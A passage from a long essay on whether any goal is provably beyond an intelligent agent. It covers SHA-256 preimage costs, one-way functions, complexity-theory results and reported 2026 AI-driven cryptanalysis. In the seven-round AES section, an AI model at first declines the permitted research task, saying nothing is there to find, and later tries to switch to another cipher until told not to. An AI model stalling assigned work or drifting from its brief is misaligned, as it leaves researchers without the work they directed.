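The sieve is still not a polynomial-time algorithm. If it took n^k steps, doubling the length of the number would always multiply the work by the same factor, 2^k. In fact, going from 1,024 to 2,048 bits multiplies it by about a billion, and going from 2,048 to 4,096 bits multiplies it by nearly a trillion. So multiplication could be one-way even though an agent that knows the number field sieve is enormously better at reversing it than one that doesn't. (A large quantum computer could factor in polynomial time with Shor's algorithm.)

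"Best published" is a necessary qualification. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but didn't name the affected systems. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed and advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves. If that assumption is right about RSA, somebody may already have a faster way to factor.

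AES is at the other extreme. A brute-force search of the 128-bit version covers 2¹²⁸ keys. The fastest attack in *Bicliques with Minimal Data and Time Complexity for AES (Extended Version)* (Bogdanov, Chang and colleagues, 2014) takes work equal to 2^125.56 encryptions, about a fifth as much. *Revisiting the Biclique Attack on the AES*, a later paper by de Carvalho and Kowada, credits the same team with 2^125.64 and matches that figure. In July 2026, *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, by Nasr and Carlini, still put the advantage of the best attacks on full AES at only about two bits, or a factor of four.

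Even these attacks test every key. They save work by sorting the keys into groups of 2¹⁶, doing the calculation that a group's keys share only once, and then recomputing what differs for each key. In one of de Carvalho and Kowada's versions, the attacker recomputes 79 of the 200 table lookups in an encryption for each key. This version needs a single message with its encrypted form, and takes as much computation as 2^126.69 full encryptions.

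The fastest version recomputes only 37 lookups, but it needs the encrypted form of all 2¹²⁸ possible blocks. An attacker with that collection could already decrypt any block by looking it up, and building the collection takes more encryptions than the attack saves.

The gain is smaller still on real computers. Gstir and Schläffer, in *Fast Software Encryption Attacks on AES*, programmed several attacks on processors with built-in AES instructions, which favour plain brute force because they run the whole cipher quickly. The attack that shares work between keys was 17% faster than brute force. An agent that wants an AES key therefore gains only a small speedup from knowing the best published cryptanalysis.

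### When brute force really is the best method

Brute force is provably the best method against a random function. Such a function can be modeled as drawing a random n-bit string the first time an agent asks for the hash of a text, then returning the same string whenever the agent asks about that text again. Each new text has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of matching the agent's target, whatever the earlier answers were, so the chance of success after q questions is at most q/2ⁿ. It doesn't matter which texts the agent chooses, as long as it never asks about the same one twice.

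Cryptographers call this idealisation the random-oracle model and use it to prove properties of systems that contain hash functions. Black describes a similar model for ciphers, in which proofs often give the attacker unlimited computing power and restrict only the number of queries. With a million queries each, a superintelligence and a program that counts upwards from zero would be equally likely to find a preimage.

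No real hash function is random in this sense. A table of random outputs for every 256-bit input would take 2²⁶⁴ bits, whereas the specification of SHA-256 fits on a few pages. AES also has a short specification. By Black's count, its 128-bit version is one of nearly 2^(2²⁶³) possible ciphers with the same key and block sizes, and the vast majority of those can't be computed by any short program.

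If a function has a short recipe, an agent can study how it works. Black notes that a proof in the random-oracle model still holds for a real function if the attacker ignores the function's inner workings. Real attackers would be foolish to ignore them, and a highly intelligent agent ought to be good at analyzing them.

Black shows how badly the idealisation can fail by constructing a hash function out of a cipher. The function checks whether its input contains a program that computes the same cipher, by running the program on as many test values as the program has bits and comparing the results with the cipher's. If they all agree, the function outputs whatever value the attacker wrote at the end of the input. Otherwise, it behaves like an ordinary secure hash.

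With an ideal random cipher, this trick is useless to an attacker. A 1,000-bit program would have to reproduce 1,000 random blocks, and there are far too few short programs for any to have a real chance of doing so. But every real cipher has a program that computes it. An attacker can paste that program into the input, add the desired hash, and get a preimage. Finding a preimage is therefore provably out of reach in the ideal model, even with unlimited computing power, but trivial in practice.

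Nobody would design a hash function like that by accident, and when Black was writing, the only schemes known to have failed in this way were ones researchers had built to fail. But the example does mean that the bound of q/2ⁿ isn't a theorem about SHA-256. People believe SHA-256 behaves much like a random function because of its design and because attempts to find a pattern in it have failed.

According to Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, designers of symmetric cryptography try to remove every symmetry or pattern that would let an attacker describe the calculation as something simpler than its long sequence of elementary steps. The hash function BLAKE3, for example, mixes ordinary addition, bit rotation, and XOR, which is addition without carrying. Addition and XOR each disrupt the patterns that the other would preserve.

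More mathematical structure in a design makes it easier to prove things about, but also gives attackers more to exploit. Aumasson's example is VSH, a hash function based on arithmetic like RSA's. Its designers could prove that collisions were hard to find, but it turned out not to resist preimage attacks.

### The cost of a SHA-256 preimage

If SHA-256 has no shortcut, finding a preimage takes about 2²⁵⁶ tries on average, or 1.2 × 10⁷⁷.

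The largest brute-force search in the world uses the same function. Computers in the Bitcoin network compete to add blocks to the currency's ledger by altering a block until its hash, made by applying SHA-256 twice, falls below a set target. According to BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026), the network's difficulty setting from 27 November 2026 corresponds to 1,038.6 exahashes, or about 10²¹ tries, a second. That is about 2⁷⁹ tries every ten minutes, so the network regularly achieves the equivalent of a 79-bit version of the toy goal.

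Matching the other 177 bits as well would take about 2²⁵⁶ tries. At the same rate, that would last 3.5 × 10⁴⁸ years, or perhaps half as long, since each Bitcoin try uses SHA-256 twice. For comparison, the universe is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old.

An agent could build a bigger network, so we also need to estimate how much energy the search would take on the best possible hardware. Landauer's limit is the least energy a computer can use to erase a bit. Erasing turns two possible states, 0 and 1, into one, and the lost information has to leave the machine as heat. The minimum is kT ln 2 joules, where T is the temperature in kelvin and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³. Deep space is at about 3 kelvin, and chilling the computer below that wouldn't help, because the refrigerator would have to release its heat into space.

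At 3 kelvin, the limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²³ joules per bit. If the agent erases only one bit per try, the whole search takes 3.3 × 10⁵⁴ joules. The Sun will radiate about 1.2 × 10⁴⁴ joules in a lifetime of ten billion years, so the search would take the lifetime output of some 28 billion Suns. That is comparable to all the light the Milky Way gives off in the same period, since most of its stars are dimmer than the Sun. An ordinary circuit erases thousands of bits each time it computes SHA-256, so it would need the output of thousands of galaxies.

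These figures don't prove that the search is impossible. Landauer's limit applies to erasing bits, and a computer can in principle avoid erasing them by using only steps that it could also run backwards. Such reversible computing has no known minimum energy per step. In 2003, Levin wrote that gates that give off no heat were still speculation, even for non-quantum computers. An agent with perfect gates of this kind would still have to carry out all the steps, which would take 3.5 × 10³⁶ years on a machine a trillion times as fast as the Bitcoin network.

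A quantum computer could reduce the number of steps by using Grover's algorithm. The algorithm starts with a superposition, a quantum state that includes every candidate with equal amplitude. Each round evaluates the function once on the whole superposition and slightly raises the amplitude of the candidates that pass the test. The probability of measuring a candidate is the square of its amplitude. The amplitude of a right answer grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds, so success becomes likely after about √(2²⁵⁶) = 2¹²⁸ rounds.

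Grover's algorithm would need 2¹²⁸ rounds, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and they have to happen one after another. At a billion rounds a second, they would take about 10²² years. Extra machines help less than they do in an ordinary search, because splitting the candidates among k quantum computers makes the search only √k times as fast. A trillion of them would still take about 10¹⁶ years. Theorists have proved that no quantum method can search a random function faster than Grover's algorithm by more than a constant factor.

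The table gives the same three figures for other output lengths. All of them apply only if brute force, or its quantum version, is the best method.

| Output length | Time at the Bitcoin network's rate | Energy at Landauer's limit, erasing one bit per try | Time with Grover's algorithm, a billion rounds a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 bits | 19 minutes | 35 joules | 18 minutes |
| 128 bits | 10 billion years | 10¹⁶ joules (four months' output of a large power station) | 580 years |
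| 256 bits | 3.5 × 10⁴⁸ years | 3.3 × 10⁵⁴ joules | 10²² years |
| 512 bits | 4 × 10¹²⁵ years | 4 × 10¹³¹ joules | 4 × 10⁶⁰ years |

512 bits is a safer choice than 256 for a goal meant to be beyond every physical agent. Converting all the ordinary matter in the observable universe into energy would yield about 10⁷⁰ joules, and a 512-bit search that erased one bit per try would need 10⁶¹ times as much.

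### What "no agent can" means

The claim that no agent can find a SHA-256 preimage means that, if there is no shortcut, no agent with physically available resources has a realistic chance of finding one. An agent could still guess one by luck, and the claim doesn't apply to an agent that already has the answer stored.

The claim about resources holds for any agent we could plausibly meet. An agent that started with the whole Bitcoin network would have to double its computing power 177 times to find a 256-bit preimage in ten minutes, and greater intelligence might help with only the first few dozen doublings.

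The part about shortcuts is much less certain, because 2²⁵⁶ is only the number of guesses brute force needs, and the number field sieve shows that the best method can be far faster than the most obvious one. Nobody has published a way to find preimages for full SHA-256 that is significantly faster than brute force. The recent discoveries probably don't include one either, because Anthropic and OpenAI say that the weaknesses don't affect the US government's new post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. One of those standards, a signature scheme called SLH-DSA, can be used with SHA-256, and a fast way to find preimages would let attackers forge its signatures.

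## Whether one-way functions exist at all

Nobody has proved that any function is one-way. For preimage goals, then, premise 1 is a conjecture.

Some goals are provably hard. For example, no polynomial-time algorithm can work out who wins from every position of chess on an n-by-n board. But there is no quick way to check an answer either. A critic who wants a goal that is easy to check but out of reach has to assume something that nobody has proved.

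### P versus NP

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP, and the P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same.

One-way functions can exist only if P ≠ NP. Suppose P = NP and an agent wants an n-bit preimage of y under an easily computed function f. It can ask whether y has a preimage that begins with 0. That question is in NP, because anyone who has such a preimage can prove the answer is yes by showing it, so the agent can answer it quickly. It keeps the 0 if the answer is yes and switches to 1 if not, then asks about the next bit in the same way. A 300-bit preimage takes about 300 questions, while brute force might take 2³⁰⁰ tries.

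Nobody knows whether P ≠ NP implies that one-way functions exist. P ≠ NP means only that every fast algorithm for certain NP problems fails on some inputs, whereas a one-way function requires every fast inversion algorithm to fail on nearly all random inputs.

Liu and Pass give an example of a problem that can be hard in the worst case but easy on random inputs. The 3-SAT problem asks whether some setting of n true-or-false variables satisfies a list of three-variable clauses, such as "A or B or not C". If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm solves 3-SAT on every input. But for a random list of 1,000n clauses, a program that always answers "no" is almost always right, because each clause rules out an eighth of all possible settings and almost certainly no setting satisfies them all.

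We could turn 3-SAT into a preimage goal by picking a setting of the variables, choosing random clauses that it satisfies, and asking an agent to find a setting that satisfies them all. A solution then always exists, but P ≠ NP doesn't guarantee that finding one is hard when the clauses are chosen this way.

### Impagliazzo's five worlds

In 1995, Russell Impagliazzo sorted the possibilities into five worlds, which he illustrated with an old story about the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss. A teacher told the class to add up the numbers from 1 to 100, expecting this to take a while, but young Gauss answered almost at once. Impagliazzo imagines the teacher trying to get even by setting a problem that Gauss can't solve. Someone who wants to give a very intelligent agent a goal it can't achieve is in the same position.

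In **Algorithmica**, P = NP or something with much the same effect is true, so Gauss can solve any problem whose answer the teacher can check.

In **Heuristica**, P ≠ NP, but NP problems are easy on average. Hard problems exist, but the teacher needs about as much time to find one as Gauss needs to solve it.

In **Pessiland**, the teacher can easily produce problems that are hard on average, but not together with their solutions. Gauss can't solve the problems, and the teacher can't show the class the answers. One-way functions don't exist in this world.

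In **Minicrypt**, one-way functions exist. The teacher picks a random x, writes f(x) on the board, and shows the class x after Gauss gives up. But public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate secretly without first sharing a key, is impossible.

In **Cryptomania**, public-key encryption is possible too. The teacher and another pupil can talk openly in front of Gauss and agree on a problem whose answer they both know but Gauss can't work out.

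A preimage goal with a random target is out of reach only in two worlds, Minicrypt and Cryptomania. Pessiland would still have hard goals with checkable answers, but nobody, including whoever set them, would know how to achieve them.

Knowing which of these worlds we live in wouldn't tell us how hard it is to find a SHA-256 preimage, and neither does the definition of a one-way function. In Algorithmica, the fastest way to invert functions could take polynomial time but still be too slow to use at 256 bits. In Minicrypt, SHA-256 could still be weak, because the one-way functions that exist there need not include it.

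Some goals might also be moderately hard in a world without one-way functions. *Fine-Grained Complexity in a World without Cryptography* (Alman, Huang and Yeo, 2025) examines the hope that a weaker kind of cryptography, which needs only a polynomial gap between the work of honest users and the work of an attacker, could survive in Pessiland. If setting a goal took a trillion steps and achieving it took a trillion squared, theorists would count the goal as efficiently achievable, but the work required would still be a serious obstacle.

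Most cryptographers work as if we live in Cryptomania. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), welcomes AI's growing skill at breaking codes because it comes while researchers are still choosing new standards. He allows for two exceptions, that AI might undermine all the hard problems in use or that we might live in Minicrypt. Only the first would matter for preimage goals.

The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow uses the name Optiland for a world where people get the practical benefits of P = NP without losing cryptography. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, he says we are running out of real-world problems that still need P = NP, apart from breaking codes. An agent in Optiland could be excellent at almost everything people want done but no better than a simple program at finding preimages.

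### Levin's universal one-way function

We don't know whether any function is one-way, but we can write down one that must be if any function is. Levin found the first such function in the 1980s. It works by choosing a program at random and running it:

1. Read the first log₂ n bits of the input as a program M.
2. Run M on the other n bits, stopping after n² steps.
3. Output M, followed by whatever M produced.

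This function, U, is easy to compute because it always stops after about n² steps. The argument that it is hard to invert goes as follows.

Suppose a one-way function f takes n⁵ steps on an n-bit input. We can make a faster one by padding the input. The new function takes an input of n⁵ bits, applies f to the first n, and copies the rest to the output. It is quick to compute relative to the length of its input, and it is as hard to invert as f because the copied bits reveal nothing about the first n. So if any one-way function exists, some program F computes one within the n² limit.

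The program F has a fixed length. Once n is big enough for log₂ n bits to hold F, a random input has a 1 in n chance of beginning with it. For example, when n = 1,024, the program takes up ten bits, and each ten-bit program has a 1 in 1,024 chance of coming up.

Suppose that some efficient algorithm inverts U on all but 1/(2n) of random inputs. Even if all its failures were on inputs that begin with F, it would still succeed on half of those. (U includes M in its output so that the algorithm can't answer with a different program.) But F computes a one-way function, so no efficient algorithm can invert it half the time. Every efficient algorithm therefore fails on more than 1/(2n) of U's inputs.

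That makes U a weak one-way function, and Yao's theorem turns it into a full one.

So inverting the resulting function on random inputs is one explicit family of goals that is hard if any preimage goals are. If agents can achieve these goals efficiently, one-way functions don't exist, and premise 1 can't rely on cryptography.

The construction is useless at any practical size. If the shortest program for a good one-way function is 1,000 bits long, log₂ n must be at least 1,000, so the input must be at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ bits long, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. At shorter input lengths, U might never run a program that is hard to invert.

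Liu and Pass call the construction ingenious but artificial, because it depends on listing every program. Levin later built a universal one-way function from a problem about fitting tiles together. Liu and Pass describe this as a step towards something more natural, though the problem was still made for the purpose.

### The Liu–Pass theorem

Liu and Pass connected one-way functions to finding the length of the shortest program that prints a given string, a problem researchers had studied for decades. The length of that program is the string's Kolmogorov complexity. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them, while a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity because they have no pattern a program could use.

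No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string, partly because some short programs run for a very long time before they print anything. The time-bounded version, Kᵗ(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t(n) steps, where n is the length of x and t is a fixed polynomial. An agent can compute Kᵗ by brute force, running every program up to about n bits long and stopping each one at the time limit.

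Kᵗ is "mildly hard on average" if, for some polynomial p, every efficient randomised algorithm computes it incorrectly on at least a 1/p(n) share of n-bit strings, for all sufficiently large n. This is a weak condition, since it could hold even if an efficient algorithm were right about 99.9% of strings at every length.

One-way functions exist if and only if Kᵗ is mildly hard on average. This theorem holds for every polynomial t(n) that is at least (1 + ε)n, where ε is any positive constant.

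To prove one direction, Liu and Pass define a function whose input is a number ℓ and a string of bits. The function runs the first ℓ bits as a program for t(n) steps, then outputs ℓ and whatever the program printed. Anyone who could invert it could find Kᵗ(z) by looking for a preimage of (1, z), then (2, z), and so on. The first ℓ with a preimage is the length of the shortest program that prints z within t(n) steps, which is Kᵗ(z). So if Kᵗ is hard to compute, the function is hard to invert.

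The other direction uses a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can tell from a random one. Such generators exist if one-way functions do. A generator's output can be described briefly by the seed and the generator's code, while a truly random string almost certainly has no short description. An algorithm that computed Kᵗ for every string could therefore tell the two apart.

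An algorithm that is right about most strings might still fail on the generator's outputs, because they are rare. Liu and Pass avoid this problem by using a generator that keeps nearly all the randomness of its seed, which makes its outputs common enough for the algorithm to be right about many of them.

An agent that always guesses n, the length of the string, is almost never far wrong, because fewer than one string in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more. But an efficient algorithm that did only slightly better than this kind of guess could break every one-way function.

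The theorem doesn't settle whether one-way functions exist, but it makes the question seem less specific to cryptography. If they exist, no efficient agent can reliably find the shortest fast program that explains its data. Liu and Pass also cite an older result by Impagliazzo and Levin about predicting data. The task is to take the first part of a string that an efficient program produced using random bits, and sample a continuation with the right probabilities. One-way functions exist exactly when no efficient method can do this for every such program.

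Bostrom's definition of intelligence includes skill at prediction. If we live in Minicrypt or Cryptomania, perfect prediction is itself a goal that no efficient agent can achieve, whether the agent is trying to maximise paperclips or find preimages.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, AI models refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), one of the best-known assumptions about hard problems. ETH, which Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced in 1999, is stronger than P ≠ NP. Under ETH, there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables. The constant can be small. According to *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026), an algorithm from 1985 already solved 3-SAT in about 1.618ⁿ steps instead of 2ⁿ, which is still exponential.

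The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is about k-SAT, which allows up to k variables in each clause. It is the conjecture that for every ε > 0 there is some k for which k-SAT can't be solved in 2^((1−ε)n) steps. If it is true, the running time of the best algorithms approaches that of trying every setting as the clauses get longer. SETH implies ETH, so refuting ETH would also refute SETH.

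OpenAI announced its refutation on 26 October, and Anthropic published another the next day. Anthropic (2026) says in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input. Both results come with proofs in the proof-checking language Lean. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, the co-author of Liu and Pass, have since written an 18-page elementary proof.

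OpenAI's algorithm counts how many settings satisfy a k-SAT formula, which is more than the original problem asks for. Fortnow gives its running time in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a polynomial factor, it is

2^O( n × log log n / √(log n) ).

The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows. So whatever the constant in the O, for any c > 0 the algorithm eventually takes fewer than 2^(cn) steps, which ETH rules out.

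But the fraction shrinks very slowly. If we ignore the hidden constant and take logarithms to base 2, it falls to one half only when n reaches 2²⁵⁶. A formula of that size would have about as many variables as there are tries in a SHA-256 search.

In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that, with the actual constants, the version of the algorithm that achieves the stated running time is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. The simpler version in the main text of OpenAI's paper doesn't improve on exhaustive search until there are 2^(10¹⁰) variables. No computer could store an input on which either version saves any work. Fortnow doesn't expect a better version to help much, and predicts that no variant will ever beat the standard method that practical 3-SAT programs use.

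### From 3-SAT to preimages

The new algorithm matters for one-way functions because an agent can rewrite any preimage goal as a 3-SAT problem. Suppose a circuit of s gates computes f, where each gate takes one or two bits and outputs one. We give a variable to every input bit and every gate. For a gate g that outputs "a and b", we add three clauses:

- not g, or a
- not g, or b
- g, or not a, or not b.

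These clauses are all true exactly when g has the right value. Other kinds of gate also need only a few clauses. Finally, we add clauses that fix the output bits to the target y. Any setting that satisfies the whole list contains a preimage of y, and if no setting satisfies it, y has no preimage.

The list has a number of variables and clauses proportional to s. If s is proportional to n, the length of the input, the new algorithm can find a preimage in 2^o(n) steps, where the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. So functions with linear-size circuits can't be exponentially hard to invert, though researchers could previously have hoped that some were. Fortnow reports that Bernardo Subercaseaux pointed out a similar result for functions that a multitape Turing machine, a standard model of a computer, can evaluate in linear time.

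This theoretical advantage is limited to circuits only slightly larger than linear in n. If s is n², the 3-SAT problem has at least n² variables, and even a subexponential algorithm for that many variables takes longer than trying all 2ⁿ inputs. A standard circuit for one block of SHA-256 has more than 100,000 gates, so exhaustively searching the 3-SAT variables would take far longer than guessing texts.

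Functions with linear-size circuits could still be one-way. The definition requires only that inversion take more than polynomial time, and the new algorithm's running time is still far above any polynomial. The padding trick from Levin's construction shows that if any one-way function exists, there is one with linear-size circuits. Padding makes the input much longer without making inversion any harder, so the padded function could not be exponentially hard in the length of its input.

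The algorithm also doesn't carry over to every NP problem. Fortnow notes that it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because rewriting that problem as 3-SAT adds too many variables. Getting subexponential algorithms for all of NP this way would require solving 3-SAT in 2^(n^o(1)) steps, and the new algorithm is far slower than that. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch suggests replacing ETH with the weaker assumption that, for some c between 0 and 1, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in about 2^(nᶜ) steps. That assumption would still imply P ≠ NP.

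The refutation is more worrying as evidence about how much to trust hardness assumptions. Most researchers believed ETH. Two years before it was refuted, Gasarch wrote down why people believed this and other assumptions. One reason to believe P ≠ NP was that many people had looked for fast algorithms and failed. Gasarch thought a better reason was that a fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem, such as 3-SAT, would give fast algorithms for all of NP. He wished for a similar theorem to support ETH and two assumptions about other problems, but there wasn't one. AI later refuted all three assumptions within about a month.

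An efficient way to invert Levin's universal function would break every candidate one-way function, including those based on factoring, lattices and codes and those nobody has thought of yet. This doesn't prove that one-way functions exist, but it is a better reason to believe in them than people's failure to find attacks. Their existence is also a weaker claim than the exponential time hypothesis in one respect, because a single function that takes n^(log n) steps to invert would be enough.

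### VP ≠ VNP

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Unlike the refutation of ETH, this result shows that some computations are hard.

The result is about two formulas for turning a square grid of numbers into a single number. For a two-by-two grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger grids, both formulas add up many products, some of which have a minus sign in the determinant. For a 20-by-20 grid, each formula has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ terms. The minus signs allow a shortcut, so a computer can find the determinant of that grid in a few thousand steps. The best known method for the permanent of an n-by-n grid takes about 2ⁿ steps.

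VP ≠ VNP means that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic's proof shows the number needed is at least exp(Ω((log n)^(4/3))), and that OpenAI's has 5/4 in place of 4/3. These bounds are only just above polynomial. If we ignore the constant hidden by the Ω and take exp and log in base 2, Anthropic's bound is about n⁴ even when n is 2⁶⁴.

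This doesn't give us a one-way function, because the proofs cover only calculations made of additions and multiplications. A real computer can also read the individual bits of a number and use them to determine its next step. In *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow explains that algebraic circuits could be much weaker than ordinary ones. For example, we can quickly test whether an algebraic circuit computes anything other than zero by plugging in random numbers, but the corresponding question about ordinary circuits is NP-complete. The new proofs don't establish even the natural counterpart of VP ≠ VNP for ordinary circuits, which is a weaker claim than the usual circuit version of P ≠ NP.

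Computing the permanent isn't a preimage problem either, because there is no known polynomial-time test for whether a claimed value is correct. VP ≠ VNP is also a worst-case result.

P versus NP and the existence of one-way functions were both still open questions in late November 2026. On 6 October, OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts covering 372 open problems, but Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that none of them brought P versus NP closer to a solution. After the VP ≠ VNP result, Fortnow still considered P versus NP far out of reach for both people and machines.

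Aaronson is less sure. He lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% when ETH was disproved, then raised it to 96% after VP ≠ VNP was proved, and says he has no idea whether a proof will take a day or more than a year. He had another reason to wonder the next day. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) describes an OpenAI proof that multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n^(9/4) steps and no fewer. He had never expected a lower bound of this kind to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP.

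Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich showed in the 1990s that if strong enough one-way functions exist, a large family of arguments, which they called natural proofs, can't show that NP problems need large circuits. So if the conjecture behind premise 1 is true in a strong form, many of the obvious ways to prove P ≠ NP will fail. Aaronson thinks the VP ≠ VNP proofs avoid this problem because they end with diagonalisation, an old technique that builds an object that differs from every item on a list.

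Even a proof of P ≠ NP would rule out only Algorithmica. We might still live in Heuristica or Pessiland, where an agent with the right algorithm could find preimages easily.

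## How hardness assumptions have fared under attack

Every cipher, hash function and signature scheme in use depends on a hardness assumption, an unproved statement that some problem has no fast enough algorithm. People test these assumptions by trying to break the schemes. Breaking a cipher is therefore a goal with a history of attempts, and we can ask how often a better idea achieved it when more computing power alone would not have.

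### MD5, SHA-1 and SIKE

MD5 is a hash function with a 128-bit output that Ronald Rivest published in 1992. Finding a collision by brute force takes about 2⁶⁴ tries. In 2004, Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues produced collisions with far less work, and later methods need only about 2¹⁸ steps, which an ordinary computer finishes in less than a second. SHA-1, which has a 160-bit output, took longer to break. Wang's team described a theoretical attack in 2005, and in 2017 researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced the first actual collision. They needed about 2⁶³ evaluations, roughly 130,000 times fewer than the 2⁸⁰ required by brute force.

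Preimage resistance has held up much better than collision resistance. The best published preimage attack on MD5 takes about 2^123.4 steps, which is only about 24 times faster than the 2^128 steps of brute force. Nobody has published a practical preimage attack on SHA-1 either.

An attacker has more freedom when looking for a collision than when looking for a preimage. To find a collision, the attacker can choose both texts and look for a pair whose differences cancel out inside the function. To find a preimage, the attacker needs a text that produces a hash fixed in advance.

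Preimage resistance can weaken too. In 2008, Gaëtan Leurent published a preimage attack on MD4, the predecessor of MD5, that takes about 2¹⁰² steps instead of the 2¹²⁸ needed by brute force. Nobody can carry out that many steps, but it is about 67 million times fewer than before.

SIKE, a method for two parties to agree on a secret key, was designed to withstand quantum computers. It had reached the fourth round of NIST's competition for post-quantum standards when Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it completely in 2022. The break took an hour on a laptop, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The attack runs in polynomial time, so larger keys would not have made SIKE secure. It relies on a theorem from 1997, before SIKE existed, so breaking SIKE was an easy goal from the start that cryptographers had mistaken for a hard one.

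### July 2026: HAWK and seven-round AES

A digital signature scheme lets the holder of a secret key sign messages, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures. The public key is easy to compute from the secret key, so recovering the secret key from the public one is a kind of preimage goal. HAWK is a signature scheme based on lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years in NIST's search for more post-quantum signatures.

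Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model made by Anthropic, found a much better attack on HAWK. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in model usage fees. The researcher in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave project management advice. Several copies of the model worked together, and after one rejected the key idea as infeasible, another made it work.

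For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the expected number of steps needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reports an expected running time of three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores. If each step of the old method took as long, the same server would have needed about 28,000 years.

HAWK's designers published HAWK-256 as a challenge for attackers. The larger versions they proposed for real use are still impractical to break, and no deployed system uses HAWK. Green (2026) explains in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* that the attack still takes exponential time but roughly halves the number of bits of security. Doubling the key size would restore the lost bits but make HAWK less efficient, and efficiency was the whole reason to choose it over other schemes. The attack doesn't apply to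 the other signature candidates or to lattice cryptography in general.

The second July result was about AES. The cipher scrambles a block of text by repeating a set of operations called a round, and the version with 128-bit keys, AES-128, has ten rounds. Cryptographers often attack versions with fewer rounds to gauge the safety margin. Mythos sped up the best attack on seven-round AES-128 by a factor of 200 to 800, also at a cost of about $100,000.

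Nobody could run even the faster attack, because it requires the encrypted forms of 2¹⁰⁵ texts chosen by the attacker, which would take up about 6 × 10³² bytes. The attack does not affect the full ten-round cipher. Green considers the result a modest gain compared with the one on HAWK.

Anthropic nearly didn't get this result, because the model at first would not work on the problem and wrote that there was nothing easy to find in the most-studied block cipher in existence. A researcher replied that models tend to assume the problem is impossible and need a lot of prompting. Later, the model tried to switch to a different cipher and had to be told not to. It found the main idea after about three days of work on the seven-round version. Two researchers then spent nearly a month confirming that the attack was correct.

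Mythos did better against some less studied ciphers. LEA, a cipher for low-power devices, has 24 rounds. The best earlier attack on a 13-round version needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of texts and 2⁸⁶ units of work. Mythos's attack needs fewer than 2³⁰ texts and takes less than an hour on a desktop computer. Mythos also found a practical attack on six of the 32 rounds of the cipher Serpent. It improved on earlier attacks against SHA-1, the stream cipher Salsa20 and the hash function Poseidon by less than a factor of ten.

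Other models have also found new attacks. *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the paper that introduced CryptanalysisBench, a set of codebreaking tasks for language models. While working on those tasks, models found a design flaw that lets an attacker recover keys from an encryption scheme called SpoC, and an error in the published security proof of another scheme, KINDI. Both discoveries appear to be new, according to the paper.

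### November 2026: a quantum attack on structured lattices

Several of the new post-quantum standards also rely on lattices. In a typical lattice problem, called learning with errors (LWE), an agent gets a long list of linear equations and has to find the secret numbers in them. School algebra would be enough if the equations were exact, but their answers contain small random errors.

Some lattices have an extra algebraic pattern, which makes the schemes built on them more efficient. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the most practical attacks ignore this pattern and treat the lattices as generic. Cryptographers therefore assumed that the pattern doesn't help attackers when they estimated the strength of these schemes.

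On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that does use the pattern. Two weeks earlier, the company had shown its results to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, or CIRG. The group's assessment, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), gives the running time for certain structured lattices as about

n^( poly(k) × log n ),

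where n is the size of each structured component and k, the rank, is the number of components. If k stays fixed, the time is quasi-polynomial, which means that it eventually exceeds every polynomial but grows far more slowly than an exponential.

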